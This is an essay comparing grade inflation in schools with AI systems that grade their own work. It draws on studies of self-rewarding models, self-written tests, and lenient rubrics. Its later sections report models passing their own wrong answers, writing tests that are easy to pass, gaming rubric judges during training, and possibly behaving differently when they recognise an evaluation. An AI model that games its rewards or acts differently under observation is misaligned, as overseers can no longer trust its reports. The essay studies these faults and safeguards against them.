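Top grades rose by three-quarters in two years in which schools were closed for months, so it's hard to believe that pupils had improved that much. But teachers needn't have been dishonest, because small decisions to give pupils the benefit of the doubt add up across a country. Suppose ten pupils each have an even chance of an A or a B. An exam would give about five of them an A. A teacher who gives each pupil the benefit of the doubt would give all ten an A, and could defend every grade.

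Checks on samples of work didn't stop grades from rising in 2021. Exam boards looked at evidence from about one school in five and changed few grades. They mostly checked whether the evidence could support the grade, which is an easier test to pass than matching the grade an outside marker would have given.

The fall in grades after 2021 can't be used to measure how generous teachers had been, because Ofqual planned it. For 2022 it asked the exam boards to set grade boundaries that would put results roughly midway between 2019 and 2021, and for 2023 it returned to something close to the old standard. In ordinary years, the boards also use each cohort's earlier exam results to predict how many pupils should get each grade. This holds inflation down well, but it can also hide a real improvement in teaching. To detect such improvements, Ofqual uses the National Reference Test, in which a sample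 of 16-year-olds sits much the same English and maths questions every year. Their schools gain nothing from inflating the results, so a change in the scores is more likely to be real.

### A common yardstick for American states

American states set their own pass levels. No Child Left Behind, the federal education law of 2001, required each state to test its pupils and report how many were "proficient" by the state's own definition. Schools that fell short faced sanctions, and the law's goal was for every pupil to be proficient by 2014. A state could move closer to that goal without improving teaching, by making its definition easier.

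The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal education statistics office, makes the definitions comparable by using a national test called NAEP. Samples of pupils in every state take it, because Congress requires the states to take part. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) explains the method with a state where 70% of pupils meet the state's standard. The top 70% of its pupils scored 241 or more on NAEP, which runs from 0 to 500, so the state's pass level is equivalent to a NAEP score of 241.

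Suppose that a state's NAEP reading scores follow a bell curve with an average of 215 and a standard deviation of 40. If 40% of pupils pass the state's own test, its pass level is equivalent to a NAEP score of about 225. If the state lowers the level so that 60% pass, and NAEP scores don't change, the equivalent score falls to about 205. In fourth-grade reading, NAEP's Basic level starts at 208 and its Proficient level at 238, so the state's pass level would have dropped from Basic to below Basic.

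Yee and Cramer compare the states that have data for 2013, 2019 and 2022.

| Grade and subject | States | Pass level below NAEP Basic (2013, 2019, 2022) | Pass level at NAEP Proficient (2013, 2019, 2022) | Points between highest and lowest (2013, 2019, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 48 | 26, 1, 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 76, 38, 49 |
| Grade 4 maths | 49 | 4, 0, 0 | 5, 12, 13 | 49, 38, 33 |
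| Grade 8 reading | 45 | 9, 1, 2 | 1, 4, 6 | 65, 52, 49 |
| Grade 8 maths | 32 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 11, 9 | 53, 45, 52 |

States clearly raised their pass levels between 2013 and 2019, but we can't tell how much the published comparison contributed. NCES had been making it since 2003, and ten years later more than half of the states still had fourth-grade reading pass levels below Basic. After 2013, groups of states also adopted shared tests with shared pass levels, and in 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that left most decisions about failing schools to the states. No group of states went without the comparison, so we can't separate its effect from the effects of these other changes.

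Some states have since lowered their standards. In NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, only Massachusetts and Rhode Island set their pass levels for fourth-grade reading at NAEP Proficient. Alaska, Illinois, Oklahoma and the District of Columbia have dropped below it since 2022. Wisconsin's pass levels fell from Proficient to Basic in both eighth-grade subjects. Oklahoma and Wisconsin had lowered their pass levels for the 2024 tests. But there was no general decline, since the number of states at Proficient in eighth-grade reading rose from six to ten.

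The comparison between 2022 and 2024 is also rough, because the preliminary findings use statewide pass rates while the full report uses data from the schools that took part in NAEP. Last time, 11 states' results changed between the preliminary and official versions.

Illinois shows a more fundamental limit of the method. Its equivalent score fell to Basic in reading in both grades, although the state didn't lower its pass levels until 2025. A state's equivalent score falls whenever more pupils pass the state test without a matching rise on NAEP. An easier pass level, teaching that prepares pupils narrowly for the state's questions, or sampling error can all have that effect. Officials can use the method to detect a problem with the pass rate, but they then have to find the cause.

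A low equivalent score isn't always a fault either. NAEP's Proficient level is more demanding than working at grade level, and Yee and Cramer say that states needn't copy it. A state might sensibly want its pass level to identify pupils who need help rather than those who excel. But it can't sensibly lower the level and present the higher pass rate as progress, and the comparison with NAEP makes that harder to get away with.

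### What the checks cost

Italy paid its examiners 200 euros a day. At one day per class, that is 400,000 euros for the 2,000 classes and about 6 million for all 30,000, before travel and administration. This is cheap for a test that takes one morning, but a university would pay far more to have outsiders mark every essay.

Schools can cut the cost by asking questions that are easier to mark, which also makes cheating harder. One Regents chemistry exam in 2001 consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, and teachers inflated it much less than similar exams with written answers, though they didn't stop altogether. But a chemistry exam without written answers can't show whether a pupil can explain an experiment. Pupils may also learn less untested material. Dee and colleagues cite evidence that pressure over test results leads some teachers to concentrate on what is tested.

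Outsiders can be lenient too. British universities appoint external examiners from other universities to review their marking, but the share of first-class degrees in England still rose from about 16% in 2010–11 to more than a third ten years later. Some of the rise may reflect better work. But external examiners usually see only a sample of scripts that the department has already marked, and they may need someone from that department to examine their own students the next year. In Italy, most of the examiners were retired teachers or teachers from other kinds of school. INVALSI found no sign of cheating in their classes, but Bertoni and colleagues suggest that some examiners may have been lenient with poorer pupils. The New York markers came from other schools and didn't know whose papers they were marking or whose graduation depended on the results.

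The hardest effect to weigh is the harm to pupils whom the teachers had been helping. Dee and colleagues estimate what happened to pupils near the pass mark who lost an inflated score. The figures are per 100 pupils.

- About 50 retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma.
- About 23 never passed, but would not have graduated anyway.
- About 17 failed to graduate and would have done so with the inflated score.
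- About 10 retook the exam, passed and went on to take the courses for an advanced diploma, which they would otherwise have skipped.

The last figure is uncertain (9.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.1), but the effect on graduation is well established. Across the city, inflation let about 1,000 more pupils graduate each year. Accurate marking harms a pupil who leaves school without a diploma because of one point in global history. Studies in other countries found similar effects. In Sweden, Diamond and Persson found that pupils whose teachers inflated a test score stayed in education for another six months to a year. In Romania, cameras in exam rooms reduced fraud but also reduced the number of poor pupils who went on to university.

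Teachers may also know something that the exam missed. If a strong pupil has a bad day, a teacher who raises her score from 63 to 65 may be making it more accurate. But among pupils with scores near the pass mark, teachers were less likely to raise the marks of Black and Hispanic pupils and of pupils with poor behaviour records. Schools also differed, with some raising about a quarter of the papers within reach of a pass and others more than half.

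An exam system can allow for bad days without relying on teachers' sympathy. Outside markers could re-mark every paper within five points above or below the pass mark and average the two scores, which would correct unlucky marks without adding a bonus for near-failures. Retakes help pupils who were ill, and half of the New York pupils who lost an inflated pass recovered by retaking. Neither measure would get a diploma for all of the 17 who left without one. If the state thinks they deserve a diploma, it could openly lower the pass mark for everyone, and NAEP would show that it had.

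## Do AI systems that write their own criteria show the same faults?

AI systems that write or apply their own criteria show much the same faults as people who do. They pass some of their own bad work and leave out checks that would expose it. Training can make these faults worse because it reinforces whatever earns a higher reward. Outside marking worked in New York because the markers gained nothing from a pass. A system that writes its own criteria has no outside marker unless its developers add one.

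Its reward can rise without better work in three ways.

| Fault | What happens | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Generous scoring | Bad work gets a good score | Students and employees who overrate their work |
| Omitted criteria | Nobody checks the part that is wrong | Strauss's laboratory director, who counted papers and ignored their quality |
| Easy tasks | The problem is too simple to expose a weakness | Managers who propose targets they are sure to reach |

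Generous scoring does little harm in training if it is equally generous to every answer, because training methods usually compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the better ones. Adding a point to every answer leaves that comparison unchanged. But if three answers deserve 4, 6 and 8 and the judge gives them 8, 6 and 8, training reinforces the worst answer as much as the best.

### Scoring its own answers

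Yuan and colleagues used a language model as its own judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). According to *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), the model scores each of its candidate answers separately, and the scores serve as rewards.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small language models on school maths problems in a similar way. In each step, the model writes four answers to a question and judges each one without seeing the correct answer. The training program then pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one and makes answers like the accepted one more likely. If the correct answer is 42 and the model accepts 42 and rejects 40, it learns some maths, but if it accepts a neatly argued 36 and rejects an untidy 40, it learns only to argue neatly.

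Zhou used the correct answers only to measure how often the judge was right. Before training, 21% of answers were correct, and the judge accepted 96% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones, so it passed 72% of all answers (0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65). After two rounds of training, it passed 94%, but still only about 20% of all answers were correct, so training had raised the share of wrong answers it accepted.

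This can happen without the judge becoming more lenient. When Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the new answers, it accepted 89% of the wrong ones in a smaller sample, compared with 65% before training. The model had learned to make the kinds of mistakes that its judge missed. Models from other companies missed many of them too. Google's Gemma accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% after it. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between the pass rate and the share of answers that were correct hardly changed.

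These results come from an extreme case, because Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without working through the problem. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible gap is smaller for a more accurate model. When the models reasoned normally and got 76% to 88% of answers right, the gap was 9 to 12 percentage points. Training with a Gemma model inflated the pass rate in only three of five runs. The paper is also a single-author preprint on fairly small models.

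Picking among a model's answers can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each problem and picked one that the model itself judged correct. With 16 programs to pick from instead of one, the share that passed the real tests rose from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

Other studies are more encouraging about self-scoring. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a small model that judged its own answers improved almost as much as it did with much larger judges. This doesn't show that self-judging is accurate, because larger judges can share the small model's blind spots. Separate judges can also be unreliable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models earned close to the highest possible reward from separate judges. A stronger judge's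 scores showed real improvement when those judges reasoned before scoring, but showed that much of the gain was not real when they didn't.

### Do models favour their own work over other models'?

Researchers have also studied self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work over another model's. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that leading language models could recognise their own text, and that the better they recognised it, the more they favoured it. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), further training strengthened both self-recognition and self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues suggested a different cause in 2024, that models acting as judges prefer text that seems familiar to them, whoever wrote it.

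Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the measured preference of models for their own answers comes from uncertainty. A model that can't solve a problem will often pick the wrong solution of two, and sometimes that solution is its own. To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and checked whether the judge favored it as much.

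One judge, Llama 3.1 8B, gave its own answer a 39% chance of being the better one when a panel of other models preferred the rival answer. When the inferior answer came from another model, the figure was only 6.8 points lower. Across repeats of four earlier studies, uncertainty explained about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for quality and for how strict each judge was. The argument resembles the statistical explanation of why weak students seem to overrate their work.

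But uncertainty doesn't explain everything in newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

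The size of the effect varied a lot. The published win rates imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7. A judge that ranked at random would average 4.5, so uncertainty can't explain the 1.7. Uncertainty could explain the smallest effect, in which Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own weak answers at 6.7 and the other models ranked them at 7.0.

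A likely reason is that a model writes the kind of answer it would rate highly, just as a student who thinks good essays need many examples will both write such essays and give them high marks. The effect doesn't depend on the judges knowing who wrote each answer, since telling them slightly reduced it. But Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so some models may have been right to rank their own answers highly.

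A model can also mark its own answers strictly and still favour them when ranking, so scores alone can hide the bias. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher.

Precise criteria don't remove the preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge work against criteria that a computer could check, such as "no commas" or whether a program passes a certain test. When GPT-5 judged programs that failed a test, it wrongly passed its own 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so both error rates were small. Its few failed programs may also have been on hard problems, where mistakes are difficult to see, although Pombal and colleagues say the bias remains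 after controlling for difficulty. Seven of the other eleven judges also favoured their own programs, though by much less, and four showed no clear bias. On medical conversations, Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own failures than on other models'.

Self-preference matters most when a developer uses a model to compare different systems. In a training step like Zhou's, all the candidate answers come from the same model, so a general preference for its own style gives none of them an advantage. The harm there comes from the model missing some of its own mistakes.

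### Writing the tests its code must pass

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest number in a list. In one training step it writes two programs and two sets of ten tests, one thorough and one easy. One program is correct, and the other fails on lists that contain only negative numbers. The thorough set includes two such lists, and the easy set includes none.

| | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
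|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faulty program | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the program and the tests are both rewarded with the share of tests passed, the easy tests earn 1.0 on average and the thorough ones 0.9, so training makes easy tests more common. Once the model writes only easy tests, the correct and incorrect programs both earn 1.0, and the reward no longer favours the correct one.

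Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls this "permissiveness collapse", and *Code-A1* (2026) calls it "self-collusion". *Code-A1* also describes a dilemma for designers. A model that can see the program while writing the tests can earn easy rewards with trivial tests, but one that can't see it writes generic tests that miss the program's particular mistakes. *ZeroCoder* (2026) suggests that models write poor tests because their training data contain far fewer good tests than programs. Each paper proposes a remedy, so its authors have a reason to stress how serious the problem is.

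Training a coder and a tester together doesn't always produce trivial tests. *Code-A1* rewards one model for passing tests and a separate one for finding faults. UTRL, which *RM-RF* (2026) summarises, also sets a coder against a tester, and its small tester wrote better tests than the much larger GPT-4.1. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one model to do both jobs without any correct programs to learn from. When that model's tests were then used to reward the original model in training, the gains were competitive with those from tests known to be right.

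Current coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, still write weak tests even when they earn no reward for doing so. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents built on six recent models to write tests for 165 applications from written descriptions. The researchers then planted faults in the applications and counted how many the tests caught. The best agent's tests caught 55%, and four of the six agents caught less than 40%. But 88% of the tests were valid, meaning that a correct program would pass them. So the agents rarely checked for the wrong thing, and their main fault was leaving out checks they needed.

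Coverage, a common measure of tests, can hide this fault. It is the share of the code that the tests run. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, found that agents' tests had far higher coverage than human-written ones, but that much of this advantage came from writing more tests, and that quality fell sharply in larger projects. A test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right, so tests with high coverage can still miss nearly half of the planted faults.

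Weak tests matter because agents use them to decide when they have finished. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 series of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance that they had missed a mistake. On average, 51% of the series ended with code that passed all the hidden tests. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. When asked whether a finished program was correct, models were right 53% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing.

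A student who misunderstands a question will mark her own answer with the same misunderstanding. Similarly, an AI agent that misreads a request can put the same mistake into both the program and its tests, so the tests pass.

### Writing the rubric

When a task has no runnable tests, the system can write a rubric instead. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.6-27B to carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, such as accepting all pending payment requests from coworkers and friends.

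In each training step, the model makes six attempts at a task. A judge writes criteria from the instruction and from each attempt, merges them into one list, and marks each attempt pass or fail on every criterion that applies. The training program drops any criterion that no attempt failed. If an attempt passes *p* of the remaining criteria and fails *f*, its reward is (*p* − *f*)/(*p* + *f*). Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

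Suppose one attempt accepts only the right requests but forgets to check the account balance first. A second attempt checks the balance but also accepts a stranger's request. If the rubric has a criterion for each mistake, both attempts pass one and fail one, so both earn 0. If the judge leaves out the criterion about strangers, the first attempt earns −1 and the second earns +1. The training step then teaches the model to accept requests from strangers.

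Generous scoring can do similar damage. If the judge includes the criterion but wrongly passes the second attempt on it, that attempt earns 1 and the careful one still earns 0, so a tie becomes a win for the worse attempt. Gandhi and colleagues argue that such errors usually narrow the differences between attempts without reversing their order. That seems right when the attempts differ on a single criterion, but not in this case.

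GPT-5.4, a stronger model from OpenAI, was the judge in the main training run. To find out how the trained model would have done the same job, Gandhi and colleagues sent it the requests GPT-5.4 had received in that run and compared the two models' replies.

| | GPT-5.4 | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria written for each attempt | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Share of GPT-5.4's criteria that it also wrote | 43% | 21% |
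| Criteria kept after merging the lists | 6.3 | 15.3 |
| Merged criteria that at least one attempt failed | 46.5% | 31.3% |

The model in training missed 79% of GPT-5.4's criteria, but this figure overstates how bad its rubrics were, because two sensible judges will choose different checks, as two teachers would. When the researchers compared GPT-5.4's criteria for two different attempts at the same task, the two sets matched only 43% of the time. The model therefore found about half as many of GPT-5.4's criteria as GPT-5.4 did when it wrote a second set.

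It also made the opposite mistake when it merged the lists. It kept 80% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 kept, but also kept many others that every attempt passed. A long rubric can therefore be undemanding. An essay rubric with 15 points for things like a title and a readable font would separate good essays from bad ones less well than a rubric with six harder points.

The model was better at applying a rubric than at writing one. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of verdicts, compared with 72% for a judge that passed everything. When the two disagreed, the model was nearly always more lenient. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. But GPT-5.4 makes mistakes too, so agreement with it is not the same as accuracy, and the model had to answer without reasoning first.

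The model improved despite weak criteria. In a separate run it judged its own work, this time reasoning first, and a criterion counted as passed only if the model passed it three times in a row. The table shows how many new tasks the model then completed for each source of rewards.

| Source of the reward | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% |
| Random rewards | 74.0% |
| Tests of whether the task was done | 80.0% |
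| The model's own judgement | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.4's judgement | 85.3% |

The self-judged model did as well as the one trained on real tests, since their scores differed by about one point, less than the variation between checkpoints. It was less consistent on a harder set of tasks, solving 36.9% of them in all three tries, compared with 40.4% for the model trained on tests. Self-judging also cost a fifth as much as using GPT-5.4.

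Models can write better rubrics when a stronger model teaches them. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on rubrics that GPT-5 had written for particular answers. Human raters compared the model's rubrics with a fixed list of nine criteria on 240 answers. On a five-point scale, they gave the model's rubrics 4.24 for coverage of likely faults and 3.97 for relevance, against 4.03 and 3.33 for the fixed list. No reward depended on these rubrics, so the result doesn't show whether the model would still write them if easier ones earned a higher reward.

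### Setting its own tasks

A system that also invents its own problems can get more reward by making them easier. If one copy of a model sets problems for another to solve, and is rewarded when the solver succeeds, training will favour sums like 2 + 2. Rewarding the setter when the solver fails will instead favour problems that are impossible or make no sense.

Developers can reward the setter for problems that the solver gets right about half the time. If the solver succeeds with probability *p*, a reward of 4*p*(1 − *p*) is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the solver always succeeds or always fails. This keeps problems near the edge of what the solver can do, but a badly worded question with two reasonable answers might also earn the full reward. And because the target is relative to the solver, the problems stop getting harder if the solver stops improving.

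*Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers a related question, how a model can judge which problems are worth training on. Before trying a problem, the model predicts how much its results will vary. The variance is highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time, and 0 if it always succeeds. For a prediction *v̂* and an actual variance *v*, the model's reward is 1 − (4(*v̂* − *v*))². For a problem it always solves, the reward is therefore 0 if it predicts 0.25 and 1 if it predicts 0.

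This resembles Weitzman's scheme, which pays managers for accurate forecasts, and it has the same limit. A manager who plans to do little can still forecast the year's results accurately, just as a model can accurately predict that it will solve an easy problem every time. The reward trains the model to predict accurately, but the problems get harder only if developers use the predictions to choose informative problems.

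### Where the likeness to people fails

People who inflate their results tend to stop short of the maximum, as they did in the die-rolling experiments, but a training algorithm keeps moving towards higher rewards as long as some answers earn more than others, whether or not the judge is right.

A sales manager may hold back this year to keep next year's target low. This ratchet effect shouldn't arise in ordinary training of the kind described here, which adjusts the model to the current step's rewards regardless of their effect on later steps. Easy criteria, however, raise the current rewards, so training favors them immediately.

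Experience may also affect students and AI systems in opposite ways. Students with more practice in self-assessment overrate themselves less. In the DRACO comparison, the model in training wrongly passed 22.1% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 marked as failed in the first quarter of the run and 34.9% in the last quarter, although nothing rewarded it for lenient judging. Some of this rise may have come from changes in the work rather than in the judging, because GPT-5.4 found fewer failures by the last quarter, and those that remained were probably harder to see.

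The biggest difference is how quickly an accidental fault can spread. A teacher who forgets a criterion one year will probably forget it again, but higher marks for her pupils don't strengthen the habit. Suppose 1% of the test sets that a model writes leave out the hard cases, and each training step raises the odds of writing such a set by 10%. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach about 1.2 to 1 after 50 steps, when more than half of the test sets leave out the hard cases. After 100 steps, more than 99% do. The 10% is invented, and real training may move faster or slower, but the fault can spread without anyone intending it.

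## Which human safeguards carry over to AI systems?

Safeguards that supply better information carry over to AI systems fairly well. Those that act on a person's motives mostly need redesigning, because training changes a model through rewards rather than embarrassment. Researchers have tested feedback, separate markers and common yardsticks on AI systems. The arguments below about expected checking, penalties for failed spot checks and truth-inducing rewards are inferences from how training works.

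### Feedback against a true standard

Students overrated themselves less when they received feedback, apparently because they could compare their own judgement with it. In an AI system, the training algorithm can correct overrating, but only if someone knows which work was actually good.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, tested this on a small language model that hands parts of a task to copies of itself. In one of their two text games, the model has to craft an item and can ask a copy to make an ingredient. Before the copy starts, the model writes a rubric for that subtask, perhaps giving 0.7 for ending up with four planks and 0.3 for leaving enough wood for the next step. It can't later change the rubric to suit the copy's results. Another run of the same model then scores the copy's work, and that score becomes the copy's reward. The game decides whether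 the whole task succeeded, so the model never relied entirely on its own scores.

To train the rubric writing, the researchers saved the game at the moment the model handed over a subtask and let copies attempt it several times. A program checked which attempts had actually succeeded. If a successful attempt scores *s*₁ and a failed one *s*₂, the rubric writer's penalty is max(0, *δ* − *s*₁ + *s*₂), where *δ* is the margin by which the success should outscore the failure. With a margin of 0.2, the penalty is 0 if the success scores 0.9 and the failure 0.4, and 0.7 if those scores are swapped. An easy rubric that gives both attempts full marks gets a penalty of 0.2, so the model can't gain by writing one.

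The table shows the share of crafting tasks that the model completed after training, averaged over three runs. Kimi is a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Who wrote the rubrics | Who scored the work | Training in rubric writing | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | None | 72.3% |
| Kimi | The model | None | 71.4% |
| Kimi | Kimi | None | 73.1% |
| The model, one rubric for all subtasks | The model | None | 67.8% |
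| The model | The model | Against verified outcomes | 74.8% |
| The model | The model | As above, plus a reward for spreading scores | 65.8% |

Without any training in rubric writing, the model's own rubrics did about as well as Kimi's. Training against verified outcomes added 2.6 points. The trained model led Kimi by 1.7 points, but this lead is less certain because runs with the same set-up differed by more than a point.

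The last row shows how much the verified outcomes matter. In that case, the researchers also rewarded rubrics for giving the attempts widely different scores, whether or not the better attempts scored higher. A rubric that ranks the attempts in exactly the wrong order spreads the scores just as widely as a perfect one.

No program could check the subtasks in the second game, so another language model judged them. Training the rubric writer on those judgments raised the completion rate from 51.1% to 60.3%. An earlier method that used the judgments directly as rewards reached 51.9% and used the judge more than three times as often. The standard for subtasks was therefore only another model's opinion, but the game still determined whether the whole task was complete.

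This is the best evidence that a human safeguard works for self-written criteria, but it is narrow. Lyu and colleagues used one model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and two synthetic games in which success is clear-cut.

### When nobody can verify the outcome

No program can check whether medical advice or an essay succeeded, so researchers have tied rubrics to other things, such as reference answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave outside models each medical question with a reference answer and had them write a separate rubric for each question. They then used the rubrics to train a small model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

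| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A judge's mark out of ten, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written from reference answers | 35.9% |

Two-thirds of the gain came from having specific criteria, and the reference answers added the rest. With a good answer to work from, a model wrote rubrics as useful for training as the doctors' rubrics.

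*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) based its rubrics on documents. One outside model read a document and wrote a question, an answer and a rubric together, and another discarded items whose answer didn't follow from the document, leaving about 102,000 questions. A model trained on them with the rubrics averaged 52.7 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.3 for a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Almost two-thirds of that lead came from one instruction-following benchmark. Because the comparison is between rubrics and right-or-wrong rewards, it provides little evidence on whether the documents made the rubrics better.

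*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) checks each criterion against answers from a strong model and a weak one. If 80% of the strong answers and 50% of the weak ones meet a criterion, it is probably useful. If the weak model's answers meet it clearly more often, the procedure drops it. A model also writes deliberately bad answers, and any faults the rubric misses become new criteria. Finally, the procedure removes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy.

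After two rounds, the rubrics' rankings of answers had a modest correlation of 0.428 with rankings from expert-written rubrics, compared with 0.393 for the next best method. Tkachenko and colleagues think current models can't properly judge their own rubrics, and they recommend that experts always review the result.

*EvoLM* comes closest to doing without any outside anchor. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) had one model write both answers and rubrics. The model earns a reward for a rubric when a small, fixed judge uses it to score the model's current answer above one from earlier in training. The trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a model trained with rubrics from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

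Lyu and colleagues got worse results when they rewarded rubrics for separating answers, but EvoLM rewards separation only when it favours the later answer. This works as long as the model is improving. If training began to teach the model more convincing wrong answers, as in Zhou's maths experiment, the same rule would reward rubrics for preferring them. This risk is an inference from the method, not a reported result.

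The evidence for EvoLM is also weaker than its main results suggest. Versions with other settings, such as a larger judge, averaged between 66.5% and 69.5%, so changing a setting mattered about as much as replacing GPT-4.1's rubrics. When asked which of two medical answers was better, the small judge agreed with the doctors' rubrics 58.4% of the time using EvoLM's rubrics and 52.5% using GPT-4.1's, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

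### A separate marker

Outside marking ended score inflation in New York because the markers had nothing to gain from passing a student and could recognize wrong answers. A separate AI judge that is not rewarded for giving high marks also has no incentive to inflate them, but judges vary in how well they recognize wrong answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of the same model with two judges, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models from different companies re-mark the criteria that the judge had newly passed. The table gives the share of these new passes that all three rejected.

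| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no rise | 19% to 28%, no rise |

Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria were wrong passes. But training reinforces whatever a judge wrongly passes, so a developer who tests the judge only once, on ordinary work before training starts, will greatly underestimate the damage it can do as a source of rewards.

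The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, but of the same kinds. In about a third of the mistakes from both judges, the criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. A criterion such as "gives the dose and explains the risk" can lead to this error. Splitting it in two should help, and Rubricon's rules already require each criterion to test a single thing.

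Better marking doesn't fix a poor rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's, even when training used the stronger judge. The trained answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These rubrics had no criteria that deducted points, so a false statement didn't lower the score unless a criterion covered it. In the ARES rubrics, about a quarter of the criteria penalise faults, which ought to reduce the problem, though this too is an inference.

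### How much does a second opinion add?

Adding more judges makes up for one judge's blind spots only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

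The nine-member panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine members agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. People also share errors, but to a lesser degree. Kohli's figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

A second marker adds least when it is a copy of the first. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, two judges from one family are worth 1.31 independent votes and two from different families 1.49. A second opinion from another company's model is worth having, but it adds much less than a second independent examiner would.

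Choosing a second AI marker from a different model family may not always help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested whether errors were more alike within a family than across families. It found this difference on one dataset, UltraFeedback, but shared errors remained whatever the family, prompt style or training seed. Its ten judges together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes, and adding a second seed raised that figure by 0.11. Because agreement between two AI markers adds so little assurance, the safest use of the second is probably to find disagreements for a person to review.

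### Checks that a model can't predict

Employees rated themselves less generously when they expected someone to check, and randomly assigned examiners in Italy reduced score inflation even in classes they didn't visit. In both cases people acted on what they expected to happen, and they didn't need to have been caught before. They may have feared embarrassment, a bad reputation or punishment.

A model in training has no career to protect. The training algorithm adjusts it according to the rewards it received, so it learns nothing from a check that never affects a reward. A developer could tell the model in its instructions that someone will compare its self-marks with an outside measure. The model might then mark itself more carefully, since it learned to write from people who respond to such warnings. But nothing in training would maintain the effect, and rewards for high self-marks would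 gradually remove it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether leading models can recognise tests. If developers checked only questions in a certain format, training would reinforce strict marking for that format and generous marking for all others. INVALSI made a similar mistake when it told Italian schools a week ahead whether an examiner was coming. The mistake is easy to avoid with software, because developers can store all the answers first and choose which to re-mark afterwards.

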